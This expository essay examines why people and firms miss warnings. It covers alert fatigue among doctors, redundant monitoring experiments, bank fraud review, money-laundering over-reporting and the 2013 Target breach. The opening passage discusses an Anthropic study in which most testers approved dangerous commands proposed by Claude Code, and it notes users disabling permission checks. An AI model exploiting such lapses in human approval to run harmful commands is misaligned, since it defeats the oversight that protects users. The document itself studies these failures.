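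The decline accounts for few of the misses, whatever its cause. If everyone had done as well as the early testers, about 179 would have caught the command instead of 143, preventing 36 of the 910 misses (4%). More than four in five testers approved the command even early in a session, before they could have seen many harmless ones. Some may have brought habits or expectations from their own work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm, since they were not working on their own code.

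In the company's usage data, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to object to some things. Plans may need changing more often, and they may be easier to judge than a line of code. People may also reject a sensible plan because they prefer another, so the two figures do not compare equally serious problems. If nearly all the commands were safe, the 97% approval rate does not show that people were careless.

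Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. James Miller would have called this filtering and escape, but people may do it because they find the prompts pointless rather than because they lack the time to read them.

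Anthropic had a commercial interest in the results, which it published while announcing that the automated reviewer would become the default for many of its customers. The study has not been independently replicated. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the automated reviewer blocked in the experiment, although a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. In data from real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. But users were not randomly assigned to the two types of review, and an AI model graded the harm.

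Even so, 910 of 1,053 people approved the commands, which were clearly dangerous. This is good evidence that approval prompts can fail badly, though the experiment provides only weak evidence about why people approved the commands.

### Twenty junior doctors

In interviews, people can say what they were thinking, which records of clicks don't show. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals between August 2024 and March 2025 for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The doctors objected to alerts that were repetitive or irrelevant, or that arrived several at a time, and rarely blamed the number of alerts alone.

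Their accounts support every row of the table. One doctor said his fatigue came in waves, when tasks had built up and he was busy, which is consistent with limited capacity. Another compared constant repetition to the "boy who cried wolf". Others had trouble telling allergy alerts from drug interaction alerts because the two looked alike. One said that after an alert had appeared 20 times in a day, people stopped paying attention to it whatever its colour, which sounds like desensitisation. The doctors also copied colleagues they saw clicking through alerts, and some felt less responsible for messages that went to a whole team.

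These causes affected one another. A doctor might read an alert carefully the first time and decide it did not apply to her patients. After that, she would recognise it by its title and dismiss it, especially when she was short of time on a ward round. Some doctors said they became more careful after making a mistake, but went back to dismissing alerts when nothing else went wrong. Dismissing alerts quickly also saved effort for other work, so some of the doctors who did it most did not feel fatigued. Doctors who struggled to interpret each alert did feel fatigued, even though they were paying more attention.

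Some doctors paid closer attention to alerts about unstable patients, while others paid less because those patients set off so many. Averaging the two groups together might make it look as if a patient's condition made no difference.

The interview evidence is limited because the doctors volunteered for a study of alert fatigue, and Newton and colleagues did not compare what the doctors said with what they did. People are also poor at describing their own habits, which are partly unconscious. The interviews show that these causes are plausible and can occur together, but not how many missed warnings each one produces.

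It may be impossible to divide the misses among the causes. Suppose doctors at a hospital miss 100 warnings. They would have caught 60 of them with more time, and 70 if earlier alerts had been more reliable. At least 30 warnings are counted in both figures, because removing either cause would have prevented those misses. Similarly, people supervising an automated system in the 1993 flight simulation did badly only when they had both a settled expectation and other work to do.

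### An experiment that would separate the causes

A factorial experiment, which varies several conditions at once in every combination, could estimate the effect of each cause and how they interact. People would review simulated payments for a bank, first in practice sessions spread over several days and then in a test session. The researchers would assign them at random to one of two settings for each of five conditions:

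- There are 12 or 30 flags in the test session.
- The test session lasts 60 or 150 minutes.
- In practice, 1 flag in 20 is a fraud, or 1 in 2. People learn the answer after each one.
- The practice sessions contain 40 or 200 flags.
- The display lists the facts in time order or sets out how they are connected.

This makes 32 combinations. In everyone's test session, 1 in 6 flags would be a fraud, and a proper review of each flag would take 5 minutes. Only people with 30 flags and 60 minutes would be overloaded, because they would have 2 minutes per flag, the same as the bank's reviewer if she opens all 210. If capacity is the cause, this group should miss more frauds than everyone else, and people with 30 flags and 150 minutes should do as well as people with 12 flags.

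If learned expectations are the cause, people who practised with few frauds should miss more frauds in the test, even when they have plenty of time. If desensitisation is the cause, people with 200 practice flags should do worse than people with 40, even when half the flags they saw were frauds. If presentation is the cause, the connected display should help people who have 150 minutes for 12 flags. The researchers should pay for each fraud stopped and deduct money for each honest payment blocked, so nobody gains by blocking every payment. They should also record which flags people opened and for how long, to distinguish frauds people never opened from frauds they opened but misunderstood.

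The experiment would have to be large. With 960 people, each comparison between two settings would have 480 people in each. But detecting an interaction between two causes, such as a bad record of alerts that matters only under time pressure, takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size. A few days of practice also may not reproduce the habits of someone who has reviewed flags for years.

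A hospital could run a simpler version with its own staff. It could not ethically add false alarms, but it could stop repeating alerts for a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Researchers would then compare how the two halves responded to first-time alerts. Both halves would still receive these, so the response rate could not change just because the repeats were no longer counted. If the repeats had been overloading clinicians, their response should improve at once, and mostly on busy days. If clinicians had learned from the repeats to expect little from alerts, their response should improve gradually, on quiet days as well.

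## Why a team can miss what its members could have caught

Hiring more people can fix a shortage of time. Three reviewers who divide the bank's flags have 1,260 minutes a day for 1,050 minutes of work, so between them they open every flag.

But a reviewer who opens a flag may still misjudge it, so many organisations have two people check the same thing. At 5 minutes per check, two checks on each of the 210 flags take 2,100 minutes, which is all the time five reviewers have. Whether the two extra reviewers are worth their wages depends on how people behave when they know somebody else is checking.

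### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose each reviewer recognises 70% of the frauds she examines. If three reviewers split the flags, the bank stops 7 of the 10 frauds a day on average. If two reviewers examine every flag independently, a fraud gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so together they catch 91%. The psychologist Dietlind Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, uses the same figures and calculates that a third person would raise the total to 97.3%. In general, n independent checkers who each catch a share r of the frauds together catch

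1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

This formula assumes that either reviewer can stop a payment alone, which also means that the bank blocks more honest payments. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of the 200 honest payments, one reviewer blocks 10 of them and two working independently block about 20. If the bank instead requires both reviewers to agree to block a payment, they stop only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the frauds, compared with 70% for one reviewer.

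The gain also shrinks if the reviewers rely on each other. If each catches only 45% because she expects her colleague to find the rest, together they catch 1 − 0.55², or about 70%. The bank's five reviewers then stop only as many frauds as three could.

If two people would each catch 70% alone, their individual catch rates have to fall by about a third before the second check becomes worthless. For more careful people, a smaller drop cancels the benefit, such as a fall from 90% to 68%. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that large teams could even do worse than one person, if each new member made everyone else less reliable. For example, if one person alone catches 90% and every added member lowers each person's catch rate by 15 percentage points, two people together catch 94%, four catch 91% and five catch 83%.

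A second check can fail even when nobody reduces their effort. Suppose 7 of the 10 frauds are obvious and the other 3 look like honest payments on the bank's screens. Each reviewer catches the same 7, so two reviewers together still catch only 70%. Similarly, volcanic ash can stop all four engines of an airliner at once, which aircraft designers had not considered when they judged it practically impossible for all four to fail on one flight. A team's disappointing result therefore doesn't prove that its members reduced their effort, and researchers also have to measure how much each member checks.

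### Crews with an automated monitor

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) is the best-known comparison of crews with individuals. Two-person crews made as many errors with an automated aid as people working alone. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which 144 students worked as 48 pairs and 48 individuals. They flew four simulated flights in which they kept a target centred, watched gauges and reported each point they passed on a map. An automated monitor told them when to act, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. All the students knew that the monitor was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

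On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the monitor failed to announce and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number. If two people had each missed 1.85 events independently, the average number missed by both would have been only about 0.6. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment was large enough to detect a benefit that big, but not necessarily a smaller one.

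The result has several possible causes because the two crew members had different jobs. The pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot was supposed to help watch for events but also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The co-pilot may have been too busy to watch, may have left the watching to the pilot, or may have noticed an event and failed to tell the pilot in time. Skitka did not record who looked at what, so the experiment does not show which of these happened.

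The researchers also tried to get people to check more. Adding the word "Verify" to the monitor's instructions had no effect, and neither did training that told people they must verify them. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but did not help them notice events the monitor had missed. People can check an instruction when it appears, but they have to keep watching without a prompt to catch a missed event.

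### Counting each person's checks

Social loafing is psychologists' term for putting less effort into a task because others share it. In classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others were doing the same. Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin built a simulated chemical plant that recorded every check to find out whether this also happens when people supervise machines.

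Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, describe two experiments, by Domeinski and colleagues in 2007 and Manzey and colleagues in 2013. People who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same system checked it less often than people who believed they were alone, and were more likely to miss its failures. But people working alone checked nearly everything, so a pair had little room to do better, and neither experiment could establish whether a pair was safer than one person.

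The 2016 experiment compared people who monitored an automated system alone with people who shared the monitoring with a partner. The system reported the state of a reaction chamber and proposed an action. To check a report, the 36 participants had to click on two readings, and if they did nothing for five seconds the chamber disappeared. They saw 144 chambers in about 48 minutes. During that time they also ordered chemicals, which required mental arithmetic, and exchanged coolant by opening and closing valves. Partners sat at neighboring desks but could not see or talk to each other, and they knew that the researchers would judge only their combined result.

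People working alone fully checked an average of 112 chambers, and people with a partner checked 85. Together, the two partners checked 125 different chambers. The gain of 13 over working alone was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that redundancy had not made the system safer. That conclusion is too strong, because an experiment with 36 people could easily fail to detect a real gain of that size. Still, the gain was only about half of what it could have been. If both partners had worked as hard as people did alone and had chosen chambers independently, they would have covered about 137 chambers, a gain of 25.

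Some of the loss came from duplication. The partners made about 169 checks in total, 44 of which were on chambers the other had also checked. If they had taken alternate chambers, each could have checked 72, fewer than they actually did, and together they would have covered all 144. Studies of people working alone cannot reveal this loss, because it depends on how two people's checks overlap.

Over time, people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners slightly less. The pairs had a clear advantage in the first eight minutes and almost none for most of the remaining time. A short trial may therefore make double-checking look more useful than it will be after a month.

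Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested whether people would keep checking if they were personally accountable. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and even their combined results were no better than one person's. Others who shared the monitoring but expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams did better than individuals. Since both groups had the same tasks and time, this is good evidence that the first group chose to reduce their effort.

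Putting in less effort can be reasonable for the individual. At a 70% catch rate, a reviewer who checks the bank's flags alone stops 7 frauds in 210 flags, or one for every 150 minutes of work. A second reviewer who checks the same flags can add only the 3 frauds the first one missed. She catches 2.1 of them on average, so each extra fraud takes her 500 minutes. If she thinks stopping a fraud is worth half a day's work, she will check carefully when she is alone and hardly at all when she comes second. People who ignore unreliable alerts weigh effort against benefit in the same way, but here checking seems pointless because her colleague is reliable.

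### Seeing a colleague's answer

In the Berlin plant, both partners worked at the same time, but at a bank or hospital one person usually checks after another. Managers then have to decide whether the second person should see the first person's conclusion. The second check is called "blinded" if the second person does not see it.

Cymek reviews several studies of such sequences. In one, people who checked a document after a very reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In another, researchers told some inspectors of metal components that the previous inspector was highly experienced. These inspectors did no worse than others, probably because they could see that the experienced colleague had found only 66% of the faults. A third study, by Cymek and Manzey in 2022, was again set in the chemical plant. When the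 checks were blinded, neither person checked less. When the second person could see the first one's nearly perfect results, she checked much less and did not use the time she saved on the other task. People thus seem to respond more to what they see of a colleague's work than to simply having a colleague.

In two 2024 experiments, Cymek tested whether this also happens when people have only one task. Participants searched images resembling mammograms for rare targets. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner inspecting the images after the other. When the second inspectors couldn't see the first inspectors' marks, there was no sign of reduced effort, and pairs found more targets than individuals but also raised more false alarms. When the second inspectors could see the marks, they spent less time on the images, found about as many targets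 as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. These pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

Loafing therefore reduces the value of a second check but does not always eliminate it. In both experiments, however, the pairs also spent more time on each image than one person did, and the extra time alone might explain why they did better. A fairer test would also give some individuals twice as long. With five reviewers, the bank can likewise give each flag either two 5-minute checks or one 10-minute check. Two people are better only if they notice different things or if one person stops learning much after 5 minutes.

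Blinded checks also have drawbacks, because the second person repeats work and cannot correct the first person's mistakes. Cymek cites a study of real mammograms in which blinded second readings detected marginally more cancers but produced slightly more false alarms.

The first checker may also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students inspected 320 images of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot arm that supposedly inspected the boards and marked the defects. The marks covered every defect in the first 240 images but left out five in the last 80. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five, while those working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups took about the same time and uncovered about as much of each image, so the students with the robot appear to have looked without paying full attention.

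The researchers consider this a possible form of social loafing, but learned expectations explain it at least as well. People working alone had found defects throughout, whereas people working with the robot had looked through 240 images without finding a defect that it had missed. They might have become just as inattentive if the marks had come from a printed list. The difference was also fairly uncertain, because the reported test statistic corresponds to a p value of about 0.07 on an ordinary two-sided test.

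### Facts that only one member knows

A team can also miss a warning when every member is attentive, if each has only part of it. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus published an experiment in which groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. When every member read the full descriptions, more than four in five groups chose the candidate with the most good qualities. In other groups, each member saw only a few of that candidate's good qualities, and different members saw different ones. These groups still had all the facts between them, but fewer than a quarter chose the best candidate.

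One reason is that a fact is more likely to come up when several people know it. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact that all four know will come up 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, of the time, while a fact that only one knows will come up 30% of the time. This is the redundancy formula again, but here the effect hurts the team, because the discussion dwells on what everyone already knew. People also arrive with opinions based on their own share of the facts and tend to argue for those opinions.

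In the case of the £900 payment to a builder whose account number a thief has changed, the security team might know about the login from a new phone, the call centre about the changed number, and the reviewer about the payment. If they discuss the customer for a few minutes and each has a 30% chance of mentioning their fact, the chance that all three facts come up is less than 3%. If all three people knew all three facts, the chance would be about 28%. The security team has no particular reason to mention a new phone, because it seems ordinary without the other two facts.

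Computer Weekly's *Three-quarters of UK IT teams beset by outages due to missing alerts* describes a similar problem in computing. Engineers replace the digital key that protects one service but forget to give the new key to another service that depends on it. Users' requests start to fail, and the system slows down as it retries them. To find the cause, someone often has to combine performance data that one team watches with security logs that another watches.

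The students' groups had only three candidates to discuss, so they were not overloaded, and more people or time would not necessarily have helped. Spreading the same facts among more people could even make the problem worse. A better remedy is to put the facts together before the discussion, as a display linking the three events would, or to ask each member what only she knows before anyone gives an opinion. But the experiment tested neither remedy, and members of a real team who know one another's jobs may already know whom to ask.

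### Alerts that belong to everyone

Some warnings reach the whole team and still get no response because each member expects someone else to deal with them. Suppose an alert goes to a shared inbox read by five people, each of whom has a 20% chance of acting on it. If they decide independently, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that nobody acts. If the alert went instead to one named person who acts on 90% of her alerts, that chance would be 10%. Newton and colleagues interviewed Australian junior doctors, some of whom felt less responsible for alerts that went to a whole team.

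It is often unclear which team is responsible for an incident. The article in Computer Weekly reports a 2025 survey of 1,855 IT workers in nine countries, conducted for Splunk, a company that sells monitoring software. Only 21% said they regularly isolated incidents to a specific team, and 36% said they rarely did. But 74% said their monitoring and security teams shared data, and 68% said the two teams used the same tools. Two teams can therefore look at the same alert without either being responsible for it.

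Three-quarters of the 300 British respondents said they had suffered outages because of missed alerts. The survey does not establish that unclear ownership caused the alerts to be missed, because respondents also complained about false alerts and having too many tools. Splunk also has an interest in finding problems that its products address. To test the effect of ownership, researchers would need to send similar alerts at random to either a named person or a group and compare how many were missed.

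Assigning each flag to one named reviewer also has a drawback. If she is ill or has 100 others waiting, the flag may sit unread while her colleagues have time to spare. The bank therefore needs a rule that passes an unread flag to someone else after a fixed time, and that person needs to know that the flag is now hers.

### The colleague everyone consults

The three reviewers have 210 spare minutes a day to consult one another, but that time may not be available where they need it.

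Suppose two of the reviewers are new and ask the third about a quarter of their flags. They have 140 flags between them, so she answers 35 questions. If each conversation takes 3 minutes, the questions use up 105 minutes of her time and 105 minutes of theirs, which is exactly the team's spare 210 minutes. But her own 70 flags take another 350 minutes, so her load is 455 minutes, 35 more than she has, while each of her colleagues finishes early. An average for the whole team would show no overload. She may rush her own flags, or give quick answers to the difficult questions that her colleagues could not settle themselves.

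Oldroyd (2007), in *The Burdens and Benefits of Information Flow*, found something similar among 152 employees of a large financial institution. He combined a survey with records of email traffic and managers' performance ratings. People at the centre of the informal network, and people who linked colleagues not otherwise in contact, received and sent more information. This extra traffic burdened them and lowered their performance, although earlier theories had treated these positions as an advantage. Oldroyd also found that people could coordinate so much that keeping one another informed made them less effective.

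The evidence comes from one firm and does not establish cause. Someone struggling with a difficult project may send more emails because of it and receive a poor rating for other reasons. Oldroyd also measured ratings rather than missed warnings. But his network data could show that one person's load depends on whom the others choose to consult, which a study of separate individuals would miss.

Managers sometimes try to relieve the busiest colleague by having everyone share information on a common platform, but this can overload the whole team. Suppose each of the three reviewers posts a short note about every flag, and the other two each take half a minute to read it. Every reviewer then has 140 notes to read a day, which takes 70 minutes, exactly the time she has left after checking her own 70 flags. If the bank doubles in size, with six reviewers and 420 flags, each reviewer still checks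 70 flags but has 350 notes to read, which takes 175 minutes. Her total workload rises from 420 minutes to 525, so she will probably stop reading most of the notes, including the one about a new kind of fraud.

The bank could avoid this by posting only notes that should change how others judge their flags. It could also keep the experienced reviewer's answers in writing where colleagues can look them up. Oldroyd found that employees who consulted both colleagues and written sources performed better, but he studied people in stable, routine work. Written answers would be less useful against a new kind of fraud.

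### Splitting the flags or checking them twice

A team that is short of time stops more fraud by dividing the flags than by checking the same ones twice. With 420 minutes each and a 70% catch rate, two reviewers who take separate flags open 168 and stop 5.6 frauds a day. If they both check the same 84 flags independently, they stop about 3.6. The second method is worse even if neither reviewer loafs, because most of the frauds are in the 126 flags that neither opens.

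Three reviewers have 210 spare minutes, enough for a blinded second check on 42 flags. If they choose the 42 at random, they will stop about two more frauds in a five-day week. They will stop more if they can pick out the most doubtful cases, but then the second reviewer may guess from the selection what the first one thought.

The Berlin experiments suggest that the reviewers will make these second checks more carefully if they expect feedback on their own results. To give that feedback, the bank needs some payments for which it already knows the right answer. Airports do this by inserting false images of weapons into the X-rays of luggage, which also makes threats seem less rare to screeners. The bank could plant a few invented frauds in the same way, and each reviewer who opened one would spend 5 minutes on it. Second checks and planted frauds would leave the reviewers less time to answer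 one another's questions.

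## How a firm can hold a warning and not act on it

Managers, not the reviewer, decide how many reviewers the bank has, how sensitive the software is, who may block a payment and what reviewers earn bonuses for. If the bank replaced her with someone equally capable, 126 flags a day would still go unopened. This is the main reason to look for the decisive cause in the firm. People's mental limits are much the same everywhere, so they cannot explain why one bank acts on its warnings and another does not.

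The other explanations also depend on what the firm did or failed to do. Reviewers learn to expect false alarms because the firm chose a setting that produces 20 for every fraud. They struggle with confusing screens because the firm bought them. Two colleagues each leave an alert to the other because no manager has assigned it to either.

Blaming "the organisation" for a failure to act on a warning may explain little, because the same could be said of every such failure. The explanation becomes useful when it names a decision the firm could have made differently and predicts what would have happened if it had.

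### What the missing reviews would cost

At the bank, reviewing the 126 unopened flags would take 10.5 hours a day, or £315 if a reviewer costs £30 an hour. On average, 6 of the 10 frauds are among those flags. If each missed fraud loses £2,000, reviewing them would save about £12,000 a day, or £38 for every £1 spent. Even if reviewers recognised only 70% of the frauds, they would save £8,400. The calculation leaves out recruitment, training and the annoyance of honest customers whose payments the reviewers wrongly block, but these would have to cost thousands of pounds a day to outweigh the savings.

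The bank also chose the threshold at which its software flags a payment. A stricter threshold might flag only 8 frauds and 32 honest payments. The table assumes that reviewers recognise every fraud they examine for 5 minutes.

| Arrangement | Flags a day | Review time needed (minutes) | Frauds stopped | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, present threshold | 210 | 1,050 | 4 | £12,000 |
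| One reviewer, stricter threshold | 40 | 200 | 8 | £4,000 |
| Two and a half reviewers, present threshold | 210 | 1,050 | 10 | £0 |

If the bank keeps only one reviewer, it would stop twice as many frauds by raising fewer flags, though the present threshold is better if there are enough reviewers. The reviewer's overload is the immediate cause of the £12,000 loss, but she is overloaded because the bank set a sensitive threshold and employed only one reviewer.

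A bank might leave things this way for several reasons. If customers bear the whole loss, extra reviewers save the bank nothing. The £315 pays for itself if the bank bears just 2.6% of the losses, but the cost and the savings may fall under different budgets. The manager of the fraud office would have to find about £79,000 a year for wages, while the department that pays refunds would get the savings. Or nobody may have done the calculation, because the bank does not know how many frauds are among the flags it never opens.

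Leaving flags unopened can also be the right decision. If the average fraud took £50 instead of £2,000, the bank would spend £315 a day to save £300.

### How organisations direct attention

Simon had argued since *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that organisations influence decisions largely by directing people's attention. In *Attention and organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien describe two ways organisations do this. Senior managers make broad decisions that narrow the choices left to everyone below them, and the division of labour gives each person a limited set of things to watch. The bank's reviewer can concentrate on a payment because other people have already decided which customers to accept and what counts as fraud.

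Dividing work among departments also makes people overlook things. Dearborn and Simon found in 1958 that executives tended to see the aspects of a situation that related to their own department's work. If a bank sends changes of account number to one office and payments to another, no one is likely to connect the two.

The figures managers receive also affect what they notice. In a 1954 study of accounting departments at seven organisations, Simon and his colleagues distinguished figures used to judge performance from figures used to find problems. If the bank's managers see only how many flags each reviewer closed, they can compare reviewers but will not learn that 126 flags are waiting. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that paying people more for one of their tasks also draws their attention away from the others. A bonus for each flag closed would therefore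 encourage the reviewer to close flags quickly and spend less time telephoning customers.

Galbraith, whose 1974 paper built on Simon's account, asked how much information a firm has to process. He defined uncertainty as the gap between the information a task requires and the information the firm already has. When a task is predictable, managers can write rules in advance for staff to follow. When it is uncertain, staff meet cases the rules do not cover and refer them upwards, until their managers have more referrals than they can handle.

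A firm in this position can reduce the amount of information it needs to process or increase its capacity to process it. The bank could reduce the need by holding flagged payments for a day, which gives reviewers more time, or by giving the fraud office its own telephone staff and authority to block payments, so that it depends less on other departments. It could increase capacity by buying better information systems or by letting reviewers contact the security team directly instead of going through managers. Galbraith added that a firm that chooses none of these four options will get the first by default, because its work will become slower or worse, as it does at the bank when flags wait.

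Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, developed Simon's idea into a general theory of what firms do. He argues that people's decisions depend on which problems and possible responses they are attending to, that this depends on their situation, and that the firm's rules, resources and relationships largely determine that situation. Studying employees' abilities is therefore not enough to predict what a firm will notice. For example, a committee may not respond to news of a fraud when it is the fourteenth item on the agenda, but someone who can freeze the account may act immediately if told the same news by telephone.

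Ocasio supports the claim that situations guide attention by citing field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues. People littered less where one piece of litter already lay on the ground than where there was none, apparently because the single piece reminded them that littering was wrong. These experiments, which took place in parks and parking garages, are evidence about how surroundings affect individuals, but they do not establish that a firm's structure matters more than its employees' workload or skill.

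*Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Mack and colleagues of American banks from 2002 to 2010, a period that includes the mortgage crisis. Banks whose senior managers gave focused and consistent attention were more likely to respond by reducing property lending. Such managers may also have been more capable in other ways, so the attention may not have caused the response.

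Employees below the top also shape a firm's structure. Joseph and colleagues describe another study, of the telecommunications company Ericsson, in which staff revived or reinvented communication channels that a reorganisation had disrupted. They also stress that the attention-based view is not about a fixed quantity of attention. A firm can miss a warning even when its employees have time to spare, if nothing in their work brings the warning to the right person.

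### When is a firm overloaded?

In *Managing Information Overload*, Filippov and Iastrebova compare load with capacity for whole organisations. Following earlier theorists, they argue that an organisation's information processing is not just the sum of its members' processing.

For example, the bank's reviewer may be overloaded while the bank has qualified staff to spare in other offices. The bank can also be overloaded when its reviewer is not. Suppose nobody else has time to review flags, and the bank tells her to open 84 of the 210 flags and lets the software close the rest at midnight. The 84 flags take 420 minutes, which is the time she has, so she is no longer overloaded, but the bank still has 210 flags to review and capacity for only 84.

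Even a correct total can hide a bottleneck. Suppose the bank hires enough reviewers and they recognise all 10 frauds, but only one manager may block a payment. If each request takes her 15 minutes and she has an hour a day for them, she will block 4 payments, the same number the single reviewer stopped before. To find this overload, the bank would have to compare load with capacity at each step between the flag and the block.

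Researchers usually measure a firm's information overload by asking its managers. In *Unravelling the Origins of Infobesity*, Malik, Karhade and colleagues surveyed senior decision makers at 249 American firms about three kinds of business software, used to manage suppliers, customers and internal operations. The executives rated each system on seven-point scales for whether it gave the firm more information than it needed, more than it could use efficiently, and enough to cause overload. The researchers added up the answers and classified each firm's overload as low, medium or high. They found that firms that experienced overload more often also experienced it more intensely.

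These scores measure an executive's impression of the firm. A chief executive may feel overwhelmed by reports while the fraud office keeps up, or may think everything is in order because nobody has told her about the queue. The main finding is also less informative than it looks, because someone who feels overwhelmed is likely to rate both frequency and intensity highly.

Filippov and Iastrebova interviewed 15 managers at a division of SoftCom, their name for a computer services company formed by a merger. The company had centralised its structure without always changing the routes that information took, and some information got lost as a result. Interviews can uncover this sort of problem, which a total of minutes would miss, but they don't measure load or capacity, so they can't show whether the division was overloaded. Information might have been lost even if there had been half as much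 of it.

### Too many reports of money laundering

Firms must also pass some warnings on to the authorities. Banks, for example, must report payments they suspect of being money laundering, the movement of money to hide its criminal origin or, as in terrorist financing, its criminal purpose. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2006) built a mathematical model of how fines for missed reports affect what the authorities learn. He uses "crying wolf" to mean reporting too much, rather than responding less to alerts.

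The model follows a single payment through five steps:

1. The payment is either money laundering or honest.
2. The bank decides whether to spend money examining it. A bank that does not examine a payment cannot report it.
3. If the bank examines the payment, it looks either suspicious or innocent, though the appearance is sometimes wrong. The bank then decides whether to report it.
4. The authority learns whether the bank reported the payment, but not how suspicious it looked. It decides how hard to investigate.
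5. If the authority discovers money laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an honest payment.

A bank that has examined a payment will report it when

q × I × F > c

where q is the chance that the payment is money laundering, given how it looks, I is the chance that the authority would uncover the crime without a report, F is the fine and c is the cost of writing a report. If F is high enough, the inequality holds even for payments that look innocent.

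Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are money laundering, and appearances are right 90% of the time for both criminal and honest payments. Then 90 of the criminal payments and 990 of the honest ones look suspicious, so a suspicious payment has a 1 in 12 chance of being criminal. For the other 8,920 payments, the chance is 1 in 892. Suppose also that examining a payment costs £1, writing a report costs £30, and the authority uncovers 1% of unreported crimes. The result then depends on the fine:

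| Fine for a missed report | What the bank does | Reports | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about £47,000 | Examines nothing | 0 | – |
| £47,000 to £2.7 million | Reports suspicious payments | 1,080 | 1 in 12 |
| Above about £2.7 million | Reports every payment | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

With the highest fines, the authority receives nine times as many reports but learns nothing from them, because 1 in 100 reported payments is criminal, the same share as among all payments. If it has time to investigate 600 reports, it will find about 50 crimes when the bank reports only suspicious payments and about 6 when the bank reports everything. In Takáts's model, the authority decides how much to investigate based on the cost, and the result is similar. When banks report everything, the authority prosecutes no more money laundering than if they had reported nothing, and the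 banks have wasted the money they spent examining payments and writing reports.

In this model, the bank knows which payments look suspicious, but it sends the same report for all of them, so the authority never finds out. This happens even though nobody is confused, tired or careless. The model assumes that a short report cannot convey everything the bank knows. The problem would shrink if banks could grade their suspicions honestly, but a bank that feared fines might mark every report "urgent".

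Takáts proposes lower fines, or a fee for each report. In the example, a £30 fee would double the cost of reporting, so the bank would not report everything until the fine reached about £5.4 million. He also concludes that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, because the authority will then investigate more, which makes a missed report riskier for the bank even if the fine stays the same.

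### Do higher penalties make reports worse?

Takáts points to the United States as evidence. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and banks filed more and more reports, but prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which receives the reports, complained that financial institutions were filing them even when nothing was suspicious. The pattern fits the model, but prosecutors may also have changed their priorities, and the data include no comparable country where fines stayed low.

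Evidence from Italy is divided. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not, before and after the inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports afterwards, mainly when the inspection had led to a reprimand, fine or other action. Both high-quality and poor reports increased. This comparison is stronger evidence than a national trend, although the researchers worked for the Bank of Italy and its financial intelligence unit, whose inspections they were evaluating. The results are also consistent with Takáts's model, which predicts that more pressure improves reporting until the penalties become excessive.

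dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, reached the opposite conclusion from data on Italian provinces between 2009 and 2012. They inferred that banks had begun to report on weaker evidence, which deterred more crime but produced more false reports. They could not observe how much evidence banks required, so they estimated it from the number of earlier reports relative to the amount of crime in each province. A province with many reports might instead have had more money laundering or better detection. The two findings are also compatible, since inspections could have improved reporting at some banks while it became worse elsewhere.

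The American authorities have accepted part of the criticism. When FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' anti-laundering programmes, the Treasury Secretary objected to measuring success "by the volume of paperwork". The law firm Orrick's summary, *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), dates the proposal to 7 April 2026 and describes a shift towards measurable effectiveness and useful information for law enforcement. But the consultancy K2 Integrity points out that the proposal does not revise the requirements for suspicious activity reports. A bank that still expects to be punished for missing a report but not for filing a useless one will have a reason to report too much.

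### The alerts at Target

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of some 40 million payment cards from Target, an American retailer, although its security software had detected their programs. They also took other personal information about up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the committee's majority staff, gives this sequence of events:

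| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | The attackers enter Target's network, using a login they appear to have stolen from a refrigeration contractor. |
| 15–28 November | They test card-stealing software on a small number of tills. |
| About 28 November | Symantec antivirus software detects malicious activity on a server. |
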